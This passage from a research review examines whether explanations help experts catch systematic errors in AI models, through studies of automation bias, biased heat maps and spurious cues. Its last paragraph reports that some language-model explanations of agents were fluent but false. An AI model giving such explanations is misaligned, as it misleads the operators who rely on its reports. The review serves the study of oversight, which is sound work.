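Their existing data might allow a first test of the second effect. Two of the ten faults were in the same predicted state: an impossible count of 21 marines and a reversed prediction of who would win. If people who reported the marines were less likely than others to report the reversed prediction, noticing the marines may have distracted them. But the researchers had trouble telling which of the two faults some reports referred to, so a new experiment would be better. It could show everyone the same subtle fault and add an obvious one nearby for half of them. Varying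 the number of faults in the rest of the tree would similarly test the effect of rarity.

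## Do explanations help experts notice a systematic error?

Explanations sometimes help people notice a systematic error, but in most of the controlled experiments the benefit was small or absent. Explanations seem to work best when they show the faulty relation itself and the reader already knows enough to see that it is wrong.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that classify or score a single case, such as an X-ray or an apartment, rather than from world models, which predict what happens next. World models can probably also learn misleading patterns from their data that a reader needs outside knowledge to recognize. But the size of the effects may differ. A predicted game state has many parts that can contradict each other, so a player can catch a healing base without any explanation, whereas a 70% chance of pneumonia contradicts nothing by itself. Also, most participants in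 these experiments were using a model to help them answer a question, while the Tug of War players knew their job was to find problems.

### The latest experiments

Many explanations are now text that a language model writes about its own answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice errors planted in such reasoning. People who flagged an error reported much lower trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as when the reasoning was sound. Omitted steps were the hardest errors to detect.

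How much an explanation helps depends on how well the reader knows the subject. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's solution best without an explanation, while people who said they could not solve the problem did better with one. Both studies were about errors in individual answers, so they give only indirect evidence about systematic errors.

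A third experiment did test systematic errors. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with a model's help. The participants had professional experience but no special knowledge of bicycle rental. The model adds up a separate contribution from each factor and shows each one as a curve. In an invented example, it might start at 200 bicycles, add 90 because the day is warm and subtract 40 because it is humid, for a prediction of 250.

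The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, which put errors into some of the curves. One curve showed demand rising in high winds. Participants practised on 16 cases and saw the true number of rentals after each; the model had predicted half of them badly. They then answered eight multiple-choice questions, each with six options, about where the model was badly wrong.

Participants answered about 33% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 17%. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about one question in five. Their own predictions were still more accurate than the model's, with an average error of 99 bicycles against 121. Half could question a chatbot about the curves and half had a fixed set of written answers, but this difference did not affect the results. Every participant saw the curves, so the study can't separate the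 effect of the curves from the effect of seeing the true numbers during practice.

### The asthma rule

The best-known success involves the same family of models. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained one on the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, although they are in much greater danger without hospital care.

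The data produced this pattern in four steps.

1. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.
2. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.
3. The model's 46 inputs included asthma but not the care that followed.
4. The model therefore learned to associate asthma with survival.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die. Of those who also have asthma, 5% die in intensive care, but 25% would die at home. The records contain only the 5% rate. A hospital that relied on the model would send these patients home, raising their death rate to 25%.

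Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care. The asthma pattern improves the test score. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care, while a doctor wants to know what would happen under each possible treatment. A world model has to predict the second. Adding intensive care as an input would help only if the records included enough asthma patients who did not receive it.

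A team studying pneumonia risk first noticed the pattern in the 1990s, while trying several learning methods. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma means lower risk. The team's neural networks were more accurate, but the team decided not to use them on patients because the networks had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

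In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, two suspicious patterns that the earlier project had not recognized. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive care was again the reason. An expert can repair this kind of model by removing or redrawing a curve.

This is a case history, so it doesn't show what share of doctors would notice such a pattern. The asthma rule was also very easy to catch, since it fits in one line and contradicts something every doctor knows.

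### Inspectors who agreed with the errors

Experts can also explain what a model's data leave out. Hoogland, Schuur and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Role of Domain Experts*, worked with Dutch road inspectors on a model that scores how likely a vehicle is to be breaking transport law. They were particularly interested in confident but wrong predictions, which can indicate a gap in the training data.

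In the first session, seven inspectors told the data scientists that violations were more common with certain vehicles and freight and at certain times. In the second, four inspectors discussed the data in more detail, which led to the conclusion that the model needed more information about maintenance and overloading. After the data scientists changed the inputs, the model improved slightly.

The third session was less successful at finding faults. Three inspectors reviewed eight vehicles, each with a photograph, the model's prediction and a chart of how much each factor had contributed to it. The inspectors agreed with all eight predictions, including five confident errors.

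The session plan required inspectors to judge each vehicle before they saw the prediction. If they followed the plan, they were not simply deferring to the model, and their own judgement contained the same mistakes. Hoogland and colleagues interpret the agreement more favourably, because a vehicle that passes one inspection may still be a risk. Under either interpretation, this review would have reported no faults. The inspectors were more useful when they described their work than when they checked predictions. Similarly, the dietitians mentioned earlier wrote their most specialized criteria before they saw any answers.

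### Heat maps in a clinical trial

Some medical writers expected explanations to be especially good at exposing systematic errors. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that explanations can resolve disagreements between doctors and an AI system mostly when the error is systematic, because random errors are much harder to identify.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this expectation in a randomized trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was. They judged the first two cases without AI and the next six with AI predictions, three of which came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat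 maps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, so the coloured areas were often outside the lungs.

| AI predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
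|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The figures are changes in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73%. With the biased models, the heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect and probably undid less than two thirds of the harm.

The trial measured diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many clinicians noticed something wrong. A doctor might see that the model was using the collarbones, distrust it, and still not know what was wrong with the patient. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which isn't many to recognize a pattern from. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the clinicians did not know AI models could be systematically biased.

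A heat map also shows only where in the image the model found its evidence, not how the model used it. A clinician who sees highlighted bones has to work out that bone density indicates age, and then that the model uses age as a sign of pneumonia. Clinicians could read the faulty relation directly in the asthma rule.

Heat maps may add little to a prediction even when there is no planted bias to find. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

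### Relying on the AI's answer

An expert who adopts a model's answer no longer has a disagreement to investigate, and so can miss a fault they would have caught working alone. The habit of adopting the model's answer is known as automation bias.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the product look credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise evidently helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to a real product.

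Language models can have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice.

Warnings may reduce the problem. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. It concludes that warning participants made them less likely to acquire the AI's bias.

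### The apartment with three bathrooms

Showing people exactly how a model works can even make a mistake harder to correct. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, most of whom estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. They all saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula.

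The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

The effect on corrections depends on that one apartment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the corrections made by people who saw the formula were not significantly different in size from those made by people who didn't. People with no model made better estimates for this real apartment than people who had one.

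These results need not contradict the asthma case, even though the formula was completely visible, because readers had to notice an omission. Each line of the formula was reasonable, since bathrooms do add value, but nothing in it compared the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms. Omissions were also the hardest kind of error to detect in written reasoning.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail overloaded people and made them overlook how odd the apartment was. The fourth experiment supports this. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

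In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. These were separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the result gives some support to the AAR/AI step in which reviewers predict what should happen before they see the agent's decision.

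### Cues that nobody suspects

An image model can learn to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, because it happened to appear with one diagnosis in the training data. Researchers call such a feature a spurious cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to depend on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images made the model give the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

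They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the model might be using spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for faulty models.

| Explanation | No warning about cues | Warning about cues |
|---|---|---|
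| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations moved people from approval to indecision, but people rejected a faulty model only when they had both the concept scores and a warning. People who saw the training images without a warning also gave sound models a median rating of 3, so the images may simply have made them less confident.

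A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on something the user names, such as stripes. It can confirm a suspicion, but someone who never thinks of the hospital tag won't test for it. Heat maps don't require the user to suspect anything first, but they sometimes highlighted the tag in models that were not using it.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations can reveal unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a way to compare types of explanation on this task and concludes that some may be effective. However, it tests the explanations themselves, and a person could still overlook the information in them.

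Some cues are invisible to human experts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that models can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts can't see it. Earlier work by the same group found that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease were using sex and race in brain scans. A heat map of such a cue could highlight tissue that looks ordinary to a radiologist.

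### From a group of errors to a general description

Software can group similar errors so that a person can work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people's conclusions are right. Their 15 participants were computer-science students, not domain experts.

The model detected objects such as trains and giraffes in photographs. Two programs produced 40 groups of images on which it did badly, and the researchers added 20 groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison. Participants saw up to 20 images from a group and described the kind of image on which they thought the model failed, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then searched for more images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its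 accuracy for that type of object.

Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images to test, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for one program, 49% for the other and 35% for the random errors. Only the first program was significantly better than random errors.

Descriptions that fitted the displayed images well were no more likely to be correct. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two programs' groups. The way the programs choose images can explain this. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains whether or not there is snow. A program looking for similar errors might collect the snowy trains that the model missed and leave out the ones it detected, so anyone looking at that group would blame the snow.

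Participants also often drew different conclusions from the same group. Three participants saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups the programs produced.

A reviewer of a world model can make the same mistake. If most of the healing bases they see are in round 39 or 40, they might blame late rounds for an error that actually occurs when a base is nearly destroyed. They could distinguish the two causes by checking predictions for healthy bases late in the game and nearly destroyed bases early on.

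Newer tools give people better summaries to judge. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines many heat maps into a table of the image regions that a model relies on, and its method detected spurious cues even when few images contained them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a procedure that finds unusual images and concepts and shows them to developers and domain experts. Both point more directly to the faulty relation than a single heat map does, but the expert still has to decide whether the relation makes sense.

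### Why some explanations worked

The asthma rule stated a false relation, and doctors had independent reasons to reject it. By contrast, the biased models' heat maps showed a location but not the relation, and the apartment formula left out the comparison that mattered. The inspectors saw which factors had contributed, but their own judgement led them to the same wrong answers.

This account is an interpretation, because the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and time limits. Even when both conditions hold, people can miss many errors. Kruschel and colleagues' curves showed the faulty relations, and it takes no expertise to know that high winds should not attract cyclists, yet participants identified only a minority of the errors. A better test would vary both conditions in one experiment, showing the same fault as a heat map or as a written rule to people who do or don't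 know the subject.

A search tree like the one for Tug of War shows what the agent predicts in particular situations, so the reader has to infer the general relation. An interface could show that relation more directly. For example, it could vary the number of marines in a lane from zero to 20, run the transition function each time, and plot the predicted damage to the enemy's base. A player who knows that extra marines should never reduce that damage could check the whole curve at a glance.

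Written explanations of an agent's decisions are another option, but they can be wrong. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studied a language model's explanations of agents that use an internal model of their environment, an energy grid. Some of the explanations were well written but false. The researchers assume these would mislead a human operator but did not test this. They suggest that a first test would need only about ten people, who would try to pick out the false explanations.
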